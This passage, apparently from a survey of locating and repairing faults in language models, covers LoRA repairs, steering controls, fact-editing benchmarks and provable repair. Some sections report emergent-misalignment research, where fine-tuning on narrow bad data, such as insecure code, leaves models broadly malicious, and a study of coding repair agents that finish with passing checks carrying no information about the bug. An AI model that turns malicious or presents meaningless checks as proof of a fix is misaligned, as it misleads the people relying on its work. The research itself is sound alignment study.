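### Two LoRAs trained on the same corrections

Zavattari and colleagues then tried to train the correction into the weights. For each model, they trained two LoRAs on the supervisor's corrections and the model's own replies to requests it had handled well. One LoRA could change only a band of layers around the located decision, while the other could change every layer. Both used the same data and training settings. On Qwen, the banded LoRA covered eight of 36 layers and had 3.3 million trainable weights, while the full LoRA had 15 million.

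A run passed if it met four conditions that the researchers had set in advance:

- The supervisor's interventions fell by at least half.
- The supervisor's workload fell by at least half.
- The model asked at most 10 fewer legitimate questions, out of about 100.
- Its score on a 50-item test of other abilities fell by at most 5 points.

The simulated supervisor watched only some of the model's replies. It watched more closely after a failure and gradually relaxed when the model did well. The researchers measured its workload as

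workload = (replies watched + 2 × interventions) / all replies

The table shows how many runs passed. Each run repeated the whole process, including collecting the data.

| Model | LoRA on the located band | LoRA on all layers | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All layers: 11 to 14 fewer legitimate questions |
| Gemma | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Band: the model never asked |
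| OLMo-3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: 12 to 15 fewer legitimate questions |
| Nemo | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Band: 51 to 92 fewer; all layers: 15 fewer in one run |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: workload fell too little in two runs |

Nine of 13 runs passed when all layers were trained, and four passed when only the located band was trained. On Qwen, both LoRAs greatly reduced the supervisor's workload, but training all layers also made the model repeat questions that the user had already answered, in 9 to 15 of 100 cases. The workload was 0.225 with the located band and 0.205 with all layers, compared with 0.385 for gated steering on the same requests.

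Some of the pass-or-fail results depend on small differences. Training all of Qwen's layers missed the limit on legitimate questions by only one to four questions, and one of two extra band-limited runs passed exactly at the limit. OLMo-3's band-limited runs failed by two to five questions. The collapses in Gemma and Nemo were much larger. The study is therefore better evidence that training a narrow band can go badly wrong than that it beats full training on Qwen, although band-limited training did better in all three main Qwen runs.

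Phi-4's result also depends on how the researchers measured success. Before training, the supervisor in the first run watched 61 of 200 replies and intervened 10 times. Each intervention counts twice, so the workload was (61 + 20)/200, or 0.405. Training the band cut this by 28 percent to 0.290, which was too small a drop for the run to count as a success. But total failures, including those the supervisor hadn't watched, fell from 28 to 10. Most of the workload came from watching, which fell slowly because trust took time to recover.

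### Learning when the correction applies

The collapses on Gemma and Nemo resemble the software patches that removed a whole check. A model that never asks clarifying questions satisfies every correction for needless ones but fails on every ambiguous request. The training data included examples of legitimate questions, but the band-limited LoRA still learned the cruder rule of never asking.

On Gemma, the LoRA needed a wider band of layers to learn when to apply the corrections than to learn the corrections themselves. With three layers, it could learn neither. With eight to 12, it learned the corrections by never asking, even about ambiguous requests. With 18 of Gemma's 26 layers, it learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones. Qwen reached that point with eight of its 36 layers, though three were again too few.

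The researchers looked for a measurement that would predict when training only a narrow band of layers would be enough. In Qwen, the direction for asking was almost perpendicular to the style direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12. In Gemma, the similarity was about 0.52. They predicted that training only the band would work when the two directions were nearly perpendicular. But OLMo-3 had an even lower similarity, 0.07, and training only the band failed there, while training all layers passed.

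They then considered depth. The decision was about 80 percent of the way through Qwen and Gemma, but OLMo-3's strongest effect in the original search was at 53 percent. A repair in the middle of a network might fail because the many later layers can counteract it. The similarity rule and the depth rule both predicted that the band would fail on Nemo, and it did. The two rules gave different predictions for Phi-4, and both were wrong in its first run. The band kept enough legitimate questions, which the depth rule had ruled out, but it failed because it didn't reduce the workload enough, although the similarity rule had predicted a pass.

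Zavattari and colleagues had decided in advance not to keep inventing rules after such failures, so they stopped there. Later runs made the Phi-4 evidence less clear. One band-limited run passed every condition, as the similarity rule predicted, and another lost too many legitimate questions, as the depth rule predicted. OLMo-3 provides stronger evidence against the similarity rule, since all three of its band-limited runs failed.

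The study was also limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters, one-line requests, and a supervisor that was a rule with access to the right answer, so the results may not carry over to agents doing long tasks for real users. An independent check supports the rule's verdicts. A person who judged 60 replies without knowing which came from the steered model found 81 percent fewer interventions after steering, compared with 87 percent by the rule.

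### A located feature and a little good data

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used the part of the model they had located mainly for diagnosis, and repaired the model with ordinary training. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, then behaves badly on unrelated questions. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

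The researchers compared the activations of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most. They kept ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

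The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, before the standard behavioural test detected any misalignment. The test began to detect misalignment at 25 percent bad examples for health advice and 75 percent for code. A developer could therefore use the feature to decide which training data to inspect.

To repair the model trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, without using the feature. This reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 percent, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

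*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how to interpret such quick repairs. Its models also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the mismatch was in good answers written for those experiments. The mismatch is a reason to control for length, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's repair had the same cause.

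Researchers can also trace located features back to the original training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Filtering out such documents might prevent the problem, but only training a model without them could show whether it does.

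### Penalising a feature during training

Instead of repairing a misaligned model afterwards, a developer can try to stop the located features from growing during fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. They chose features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

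penalty = [max(0, new activation − original activation)]²

If the original activation is 2 and training raises it to 5, the penalty is 9. If training lowers it to 1, the penalty is zero. For features that fall with misalignment, the same penalty applies to decreases instead of increases. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the total penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found features linked to misalignment in a model trained on bad financial advice, then used them in a penalty while training on six other subjects. The test was unusually strict because the model had to keep giving bad advice on one subject without becoming malicious on others. At one setting, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93 percent on average. Performance on the intended subject fell by about 4 percent, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

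The choice of features mattered, since penalising random features, or those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. Restricting which layers could change also helped. When all layers could change, a very strong penalty cut misalignment from 40 to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 percent with almost no extra incoherence.

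Longer training brought the misalignment back, even with a strong penalty on the first set of features and with the later layers frozen. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model removed it again, so the cause lay at that layer or earlier. A new search found other features at layer 20 that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. The first set was a real location for the behaviour, but further training brought the behaviour back through other features.

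### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, imposes a stricter limit by removing chosen directions from the activations throughout training. According to Nadaf, they took the directions from differences between a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and reduced misalignment about tenfold. Steering can remove a direction in the same way, but here the removal happens while the weights are changing, so the model can't use that direction to fit the examples.

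Nadaf used a similar method on Qwen2.5-14B but found the directions before any harmful training. He gave the model identical answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, then used the differences in activations to find a small set of "persona" directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent.

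Removing the directions hurt performance on the narrow training task much more than the penalty in *BLOCK-EM* did. The model's success rate fell from 90 percent to zero. That task was to give bad advice, and the same judge scored both the advice and the misalignment, so anything that made the model behave better overall would have lowered the task score. Still, the experiment can't show that removing the directions prevents broad misalignment while preserving a wanted skill. The random control also matched only the number of directions, not how much of the model's activity they accounted for.

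How training uses a located direction matters as much as which direction it is. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reduced misalignment by keeping fine-tuning perpendicular to a persona direction. But Nadaf reports that when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent, which they explain as training compensating for the push. Adding the unwanted trait during training, to reduce the pressure on the weights to learn it, can work in ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, however, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that this can stop the model from learning the task at all.

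The training method can also change whether there is anything to repair. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using either LoRA with a low rank or full fine-tuning. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time after LoRA and 0.3 percent of the time after full fine-tuning. Restricting how the weights can change is therefore not always safer, though the difference here is small in absolute terms.

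The same directions were far less useful for repairing a finished model. When Nadaf removed them from the activations of an already misaligned model, misaligned answers fell by only 36 percent. Preventing the weights from changing along those directions during training had no effect, and three edits to the finished weights also failed. In one, Nadaf removed the directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added them back to the activations at increasing strength. The misalignment returned at the same strength as in the unedited model. Only 0.3 percent of the total weight change from fine-tuning was along the persona directions.

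## Checking that a model has been repaired

When Nadaf removed persona directions during training, misaligned answers fell to zero, but the model also no longer succeeded at its training task. Someone who ran only the misalignment test would have reported a complete repair, so the range of tests matters as much as the score on any one of them.

### Ten tests and the wrong repairs they expose

Each test in this table can expose a wrong repair that the others miss. The examples come from a model that writes wrong signs in determinants and from an edit that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris.

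| Test | Example | Wrong repair it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Original failures | The determinants with a wrong sign | One that has no effect |
| Fresh cases of the same fault | Newly generated matrices | One that fits only the examples used to build it |
| Paraphrases | "Which city has the Space Needle?" | One tied to a single wording |
| Logical consequences | The Space Needle is now in France | One that leaves related facts contradicting the new answer |
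| Near neighbours | Other Seattle landmarks stay in Seattle | One that spreads to similar subjects |
| Correct cases that use the same component | Minus signs that were already right | One that removes a useful function along with the fault |
| General ability | Translation, arithmetic, reading | One that damages the whole model |
| Free generation | A full answer in the model's own words | One that gives the right first word and then nonsense |
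| Several repairs at once | A thousand edited facts | One that overwrites earlier repairs |
| Further training | The same tests after unrelated fine-tuning | One that soon wears off |

Localization can help a developer choose these tests even when it doesn't help with the repair. Once Agarwal and colleagues knew that a direction raised the score of the minus sign, they could check cases where a minus sign was correct, and they found most of the damage there.

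A developer should also run every test on the unrepaired model. If that model already passes a test of the wanted change, a pass after the repair is no evidence that the repair worked. Coding agents often overlook this. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) took the checks that agents had run while fixing bugs and reran them on both the buggy program and the developers' fix. Of the passing checks that could be compared, 46 percent gave no information about the bug, and in 23.8 percent of runs the agent finished with only such checks as evidence. Telling agents how each check came out on the buggy program reduced that share by 7.8 percentage points, with no measurable loss in successful repairs.

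### Three scores for an edited fact

Researchers usually measure fact edits with three scores. Suppose an edit should make a model complete "Paris is located in" with "Italy". In Hase and colleagues' versions, every score uses the probability of the new answer, "Italy", and only the prompt changes.

The rewrite score, which was also used to compare layers, tests the edited prompt. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of that prompt, such as "Paris is situated in", and averages the results.

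rewrite or paraphrase score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p after − p before| / (0.5 + |p before − 0.5|), on a similar subject such as Marseille

If the edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.92 on the original prompt, the rewrite score is 0.90/0.98, or 0.92. If it raises p from 0.03 to 0.61 on a rewording, the paraphrase score is 0.58/0.97, or 0.60. For Marseille, p should not change. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.28, it has changed by 0.18 out of a possible 0.90, so the neighbourhood score is 1 − 0.18/0.90, or 0.80.

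This neighbourhood score measures only the probability of "Italy", so it can miss other damage. If an edit damaged the model so badly that it completed "Marseille is located in" with gibberish, the probability of "Italy" would hardly change and the score would stay close to 1. Because the score is an average, 0.9 could also mean either that every neighbour changed a little or that one in ten changed completely.

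Many studies of edited facts use an easier test, which counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A new answer with a probability of 2 percent passes if the old answer has fallen to 1 percent, even though the model would probably write something else.

### Consequences, negations and true-or-false questions

Two benchmarks extended these tests to facts that follow from an edit. MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) consists of questions that require a chain of facts, such as which language people speak in the country where the Space Needle stands. RippleEdits (Cohen et al., 2024) covers a wider range of consequences, including facts that should stay as they were. In both studies, edited models often gave the new fact when asked for it directly but failed to use it when answering related questions.

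Such failures could mean only that multi-step questions are hard. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, therefore used questions that needed no extra reasoning. They applied nine editing methods to two models, making 2,000 edits per dataset. For example, they edited a model to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French, then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, inserting "is not English" and then asking what her mother tongue is. In both cases "English" is a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Llama-3-8B, edited with MEMIT, produced the edit's target word.

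| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

On the first three datasets, the edit seems to have linked the name to the word "English" almost regardless of how the sentence related them. On Wiki-CounterFact, the model rarely gave the target word after "is not", although Liu and colleagues describe a collapse on all four datasets. The comparison also lacks a baseline from the unedited model. Language models are often poor at negation, so the unedited model might complete "is not" with "French" nearly as often. If so, the edited fact would be no worse than one learned in ordinary training.

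Another test is to ask the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4 percent of direct prompts but judged only 37.3 percent of the matching statements true. The test also needs false statements, because otherwise a model that answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score.

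*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test with four options: the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". The model's choice can show whether a failed edit left the old answer in place or left the model confused.

A model that does poorly on one kind of test may still be able to use the new fact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) found that edits with ROME and MEMIT overfitted to the subject in more than half of cases on every model tested. The same edited models could still give correct and fluent answers on tests designed to make them combine the new fact with others.

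### Letting the model write the answer

Much of the early success of model editing came from how researchers scored the answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions from three existing collections. They used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers, one edit at a time. On Llama-2-7B, the methods corrected 38.5 percent on average, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96 percent.

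The gap came mainly from the change in scoring rather than from the new questions. Averaged across three models, the older scoring gave 95.6 percent on QAEdit and 96.5 percent on CounterFact, while more realistic scoring gave 38.9 and 55.7 percent.

The older scoring used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time. For the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test checks whether the model predicts "Wilhelm", then supplies "Wilhelm" whatever the model predicted and checks the next token. A model that would have begun with "Albert" can still get most of the tokens right. The test also stops at the end of the correct answer, so it leaves out anything the model would have written next.

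Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each difference using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in an added memory.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
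| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Judge the whole answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

Letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop for all four methods. One edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the expected "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". A reader could still pick out the right name from the repetitions, so part of this drop comes from models failing to stop, not from a missing fact, though both are failures for someone using the model.

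Steering needs the same test. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the OLMo model to put more social events into its stories. The strongest setting raised the average share of social events by 26 percentage points, but that average would not show the problems in individual stories. Automatic checks flagged 8 of the 100 stories for disruptive repetition and 5 for degenerate text, and 7 contained no events at all. Some stories may fall into more than one of these groups.

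### Many edits, then more training

A developer who repairs one fact will probably want to repair others. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate across the six methods and three models fell to about 9 percent under realistic scoring. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2 percent of questions. FT-M did best, with 23 to 53 percent, but on Llama-3-8B it scored only 0.4 percent on unrelated questions, which the edits should not have affected. Tests on a smaller set of MEMIT edits showed that later edits were undoing earlier ones, and that each new batch worked less well than the last.

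Part of the problem was how researchers had applied fine-tuning. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, point out that researchers usually trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next. Ordinary training goes through all the examples repeatedly. Switching to that order raised FT-M's success on 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B from 75.3 to 99.7 percent, and that of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from 3.8 to 90.5 percent. Specialised editing methods had looked better than they were because the fine-tuning baseline was badly run. Switching the order does change the task slightly, because it requires access to all the earlier edits whenever a new one arrives.

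LocFT-BF fine-tunes a single chosen site in the model, and its developers reported that it could make 100,000 edits without sacrificing general ability. *KLOD* (2026) later tested it by making 3,000 edits in Llama-3-8B and letting the model write its own answers to 500 of the edited prompts and to rewordings of them. With LocFT-BF, the model gave the new answer to 99.8 percent of the edited prompts but only 53 percent of the rewordings, and its general ability score fell from 62.1 to 41.9. With KLOD's own method, the score fell only to 60.8, and the model gave the new answer to 99.6 percent of the edited prompts and 48 percent of the rewordings.

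Newer methods have therefore largely solved the problem of retaining many edits when the prompt stays the same. In *ALOE* (2026), which also required exact answers, ROME and MEMIT again lost almost all their edits to CounterFact facts on two Llama models. The paper's new method kept at least 95.5 percent of its edits in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with up to 1,301 edits. Editing doesn't always cause general damage either. After Park and Jo edited their two diffusion models, the average score on six unrelated benchmarks stayed within 0.5 points of the original for one model and 1.8 points for the other.

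Edits that survive other edits may still not survive ordinary training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning questions. In the worst case with LoRA, success on 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B fell from 93.2 to 50.5 percent. Comparing success rates before and after can understate the loss, because fine-tuning sometimes makes failed edits start to work. They therefore also measured

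edit flip ratio = successful edits that fail after fine-tuning / all edits that succeeded before it

If 90 of 100 edits work before fine-tuning and 90 work after it, the success rate hasn't changed. But ten of the edits that worked may have failed while the ten that hadn't worked began to, which gives a flip ratio of 10/90, or 11 percent.

Training only the layers that the editing method had not changed removed more edits than training every layer. A developer therefore can't protect a repair just by freezing the repaired weights, and has to test it again after any further training.

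### Comparing the repair with something simpler

A repair can pass many of these tests for reasons unrelated to the chosen location. The simplest control is to run the unrepaired model again. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a question that a model got wrong once may come out right on the next try. If a model answers a type of question correctly 30 percent of the time, about 30 of 100 recorded failures will come out right on a single rerun without any repair. With five reruns, about 83 of the 100 will get at least one right answer. Some recorded successes will turn into failures for the same reason, and a careless tester would blame the repair for them. Jha's comparison of targeted edits with fresh attempts shows how much this control can matter.

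A prompt is another easy control. Prompting usually beat steering in *AxBench*, but it didn't reduce the needless questions asked by Zavattari and colleagues' agents. Training all layers with the same data and effort shows whether restricting the change helped. A developer can't assume the answer, because it varies. For Zavattari and colleagues, training all layers passed more often than training only a band of them. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, training several layers or the whole model did so badly that the researchers dropped it.

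Researchers can test whether the location matters by comparing a repair there with a repair at a random site. Gu and colleagues ran this control on MENT, their neuron-patching method, by replacing the neurons' attribution scores with random numbers. Wang and Veitch showed that the comparison is fair only if researchers search equally hard for a good change at both sites.

For steering, the usual control is a random direction of equal size. Li and Li (2026) show in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* why one or two random directions aren't enough. They studied models that must choose whether to call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. They used a classifier to check the activations for signs of a particular mistake, and steered only the cases it flagged. The table gives the net gain in correct decisions, out of 548.

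| Model | Chosen direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | +25 on average, +50 at best |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | +29 on average |

Random directions produced real gains, probably because many of the flagged decisions were already wrong, so almost any change of answer had a fair chance of helping. On Mistral, the chosen direction did worse than a typical random one. On three other models, Li and Li found that the chosen direction beat all 59 random ones they compared it with. If it were no better than the others, it would come first out of 60 one time in 60, which gives a p-value of 0.017.

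They also tried raising or lowering the scores of the four actions directly, which doesn't require finding anything inside the model. On Qwen3-8B, this corrected 37 errors, compared with 38 for steering. Steering turned 14 errors into different errors, compared with 21 for changing the scores, but that difference could be due to chance.

Beating random directions still doesn't prove that the chosen direction represents the intended concept. In a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with any given direction, so beating it is a weak test. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used a harder control, built from the same examples as the chosen direction but with randomly chosen signs. These control directions often pointed partly the same way as the chosen direction, and a quarter had a cosine similarity with it above 0.5. The more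 similar they were, the better they worked. The chosen direction may therefore fail to beat the controls only because some of them are nearly identical to it, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the controls are to the chosen direction.

A direction taken from a different task avoids both problems. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales such a direction to the same length as the chosen one, and also tests the chosen direction at the size of the model's natural changes. Directions of the same length can still disturb the model by different amounts, so Luo and colleagues match their controls by how much they change the model's output on unrelated text.

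### Fixing the site and dose before the final test

Searching many sites and doses can make a poor repair look good. Suppose a developer tries 40 sites at 10 doses on 50 failures, and each of the 400 settings has a true success rate of 10 percent. A typical setting will correct about five of the 50 failures. But if the results are independent, there is about a 72 percent chance that at least one setting will correct 12 or more. The developer would then choose the best setting and report a success rate of at least 24 percent, although it would correct only about 10 percent of new failures. Real settings tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, which makes this effect smaller, and in Raj's steering experiments it was negligible.

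A search for the best site to edit is also little help if it measures only success on the edited prompts. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tried 160 sites in Llama-3-8B, and nearly all of them gave almost perfect success on those prompts. Edits carried over to rewordings best when made in the early layers, but general ability survived best when they were made in later ones.

The remedy is to use separate sets of cases for finding the site, choosing the dose and judging the result, and to look at the last set only once. If the developer changes the repair after looking, that set has been used to choose the repair as well as to judge it. Agarwal and colleagues' preregistered plan fixed the layers, the method for computing the direction and the pass marks. Li and Li also fixed their doses, random directions and pass marks in advance for three models.

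To meet one of those pass marks, more than half of the decisions that steering had moved away from the original mistake had to end up right, by a margin too large to be chance. Qwen3-8B passed with 73 percent. Qwen3-4B reached 58 percent and Gemma-2-9B reached 63 percent, but with so few cases the true shares could have been below half, so Li and Li declined to call either result a repair. They calculate that about 30 moved decisions are enough to distinguish 73 percent from half, while 245 would be needed for 58 percent.

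Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, turns these precautions into a procedure with three stages:

1. **Predict.** State what the proposed mechanism implies, fix the pass mark, and test the prediction on new models.
2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and report the size of the effect.
3. **Validate.** Apply the claim to a different kind of case without adjusting any settings.

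Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. The proposed mechanism was a set of internal dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their pass marks. A surviving prediction separated 300 new networks almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97). Interfering with the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

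The number of rejected hypotheses is a good sign, because a test that every hypothesis passes provides no evidence for any of them. But Bugaud's interventions were meant to break a behaviour and show that it depended on the mechanism. Checking a repair also requires counting the cases the model previously got right that the repair breaks.

### Mended cases and broken cases

Most models are right far more often than they are wrong on tasks that people trust them with, so even a low breakage rate can outweigh a high success rate. If a share f of cases fail, and a repair mends a share r of the failures and breaks a share b of the rest, then out of N cases

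mended = N × f × r

broken = N × (1 − f) × b

Suppose a repair fixes 80 percent of failures and breaks 5 percent of correct cases. The table shows what this repair does to 1,000 cases at different failure rates.

| Cases that fail before the repair | Mended | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | +375 |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | +120 |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | −8 |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | −42 |

At a failure rate of 5 percent, the repair makes the model slightly worse. To improve the model, it would have to break fewer than f × r / (1 − f) of the correct cases, or 4.2 percent. Researchers often test on equal numbers of failures and successes, as in the first row, which makes the same repair look excellent.

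The steering results for sign errors look much worse on this basis. If 5 percent of a model's minus signs in determinants were wrong, removing the minus direction at the rates Agarwal and colleagues measured would correct about 14 of every 1,000 minus signs in Qwen and make 394 others wrong. In Llama, it would correct at most 17 and make about 900 others wrong.

Li and Li's gain of 55 decisions on Phi-3.5-mini has the same weakness. Steering corrected 107 errors and broke 52 correct decisions, which was a net gain only because Phi had been wrong on more than half of the 548 test cases. If steering corrected and broke decisions at the same rates in a model that was wrong 5 percent of the time, it would correct about 19 cases per 1,000 and break 187.

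The measured damage also depends on which correct cases the researcher counts. Phi's 52 broken decisions were 20 percent of all the decisions it had got right, but 56 percent of the 93 correct ones that were steered. In one of Li and Li's examples, steering made the model ask the user for information instead of calling a flight-search tool. This fixed the case where the user hadn't given a departure city but broke the one where the request was already complete. In a third case, where the model should have declined because the tool couldn't answer the question, steering replaced one error with another.

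Finding no breakage is reassuring only if the test was large enough. If a repair breaks a share b of previously correct cases, the chance of seeing no breakage in n checks of such cases is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for b gives the highest breakage rate reasonably compatible with a clean result.

| Checks with no breakage | Breakage rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
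| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row comes from steering Qwen3-8B, which broke none of its 211 correct decisions, but the classifier had flagged only six of them. The second row comes from Qwen's results on integration by parts, where removing the minus direction flipped 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of 50 correct ones. If 5 percent of the minus signs were wrong, this would fix about 19 per 1,000, while a breakage rate of 5.8 percent would break about 55 correct ones. To be reasonably sure of a net benefit, we would need to check about 150 correct signs and find none broken.

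These sums treat every error as equally serious. A developer who fears some errors more than others has to weight them before subtracting.

### Repairs with a mathematical guarantee

For some networks, a developer can prove that a repair works on chosen inputs instead of estimating from tests whether it works. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a method that starts with a list of inputs and the output each must have. The method finds the smallest change to one layer that satisfies the whole list, or proves that no change to that layer can.

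A repair is hard to check because changing a weight in an ordinary network can have two effects. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Changing a weight alters how much an active neuron contributes, but it can also switch neurons on or off, so the output may change unpredictably. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are active, and the repaired copy calculates their values. Changing a layer in the repaired copy can't switch any neurons on or off, so for any given input, the output changes in proportion to the change in that layer's weights.

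In one of their examples, a tiny network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired network must return something between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If a, b and c are changes to three of its weights, the new outputs are

output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

Setting a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = 0 gives −0.8 and −0.1, which meet both requirements. Finding the smallest such change is a linear programming problem, which existing software can solve even with many thousands of weights.

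Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to an image classifier with 727,626 weights and 752 photographs that models often misclassify. They tried to repair each of ten layers separately. Seven layers had a repair that made the classifier label all 752 photographs correctly, two provably had none, and the calculation ran out of time for the remaining one. In the best layer, the repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 to 15.4 points for fine-tuning that also corrected all 752. They chose that layer using the same ordinary photographs, so 5.3 probably slightly understates the loss.

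The guarantee can also cover infinitely many inputs if they form a simple shape. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired every image on the lines between 100 clear digits and foggy versions of them. Accuracy on other foggy digits, which the guarantee did not cover, rose from 19.5 to as much as 65.5 percent, but fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 79.5 percent. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the method could guarantee safe advice only on ten flat slices of a five-dimensional space, because the full space was too large to analyse. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other unsafe cases and broke none of 5,466 safe ones, while fine-tuning broke 650.

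Later methods extended such guarantees to larger networks, usually by limiting what they change. According to *RepTran* (2026), a method called PRoViT handles image transformers by repairing only their last layer. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) aims to keep a classifier's answer the same under any small enough change to an image, and reports success on all 1,000 such requirements for a Tiny ImageNet network.

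*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired two transformers that classify text by changing the layer just before the final one. The method takes a list of failures to fix and a list of correct cases to preserve, and requires the right class to outscore the others by a set margin in every case. Because it uses an approximation that holds only for small changes, it works in steps and checks the finished network exactly. It fixed every listed failure, preserved every listed correct case, and did up to 18.8 percentage points better than fine-tuning methods on new adversarial texts. It also guarantees that the answer won't change if the vector entering the repaired layer moves by less than a calculated distance. But rewording a sentence may move that vector much further, so the method doesn't guarantee the same answer for paraphrases.

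None of these methods repaired a model that writes free text. In principle, a similar method could guarantee that Qwen ranks the right sign above the wrong one after each text on a list. But there are more than 10²⁰ 4×4 matrices with whole-number entries between −9 and 9, and Qwen can write out the working for each one in many ways. If it writes the steps differently from the listed text, the guarantee does not apply.

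## Choosing a repair once the failure is located

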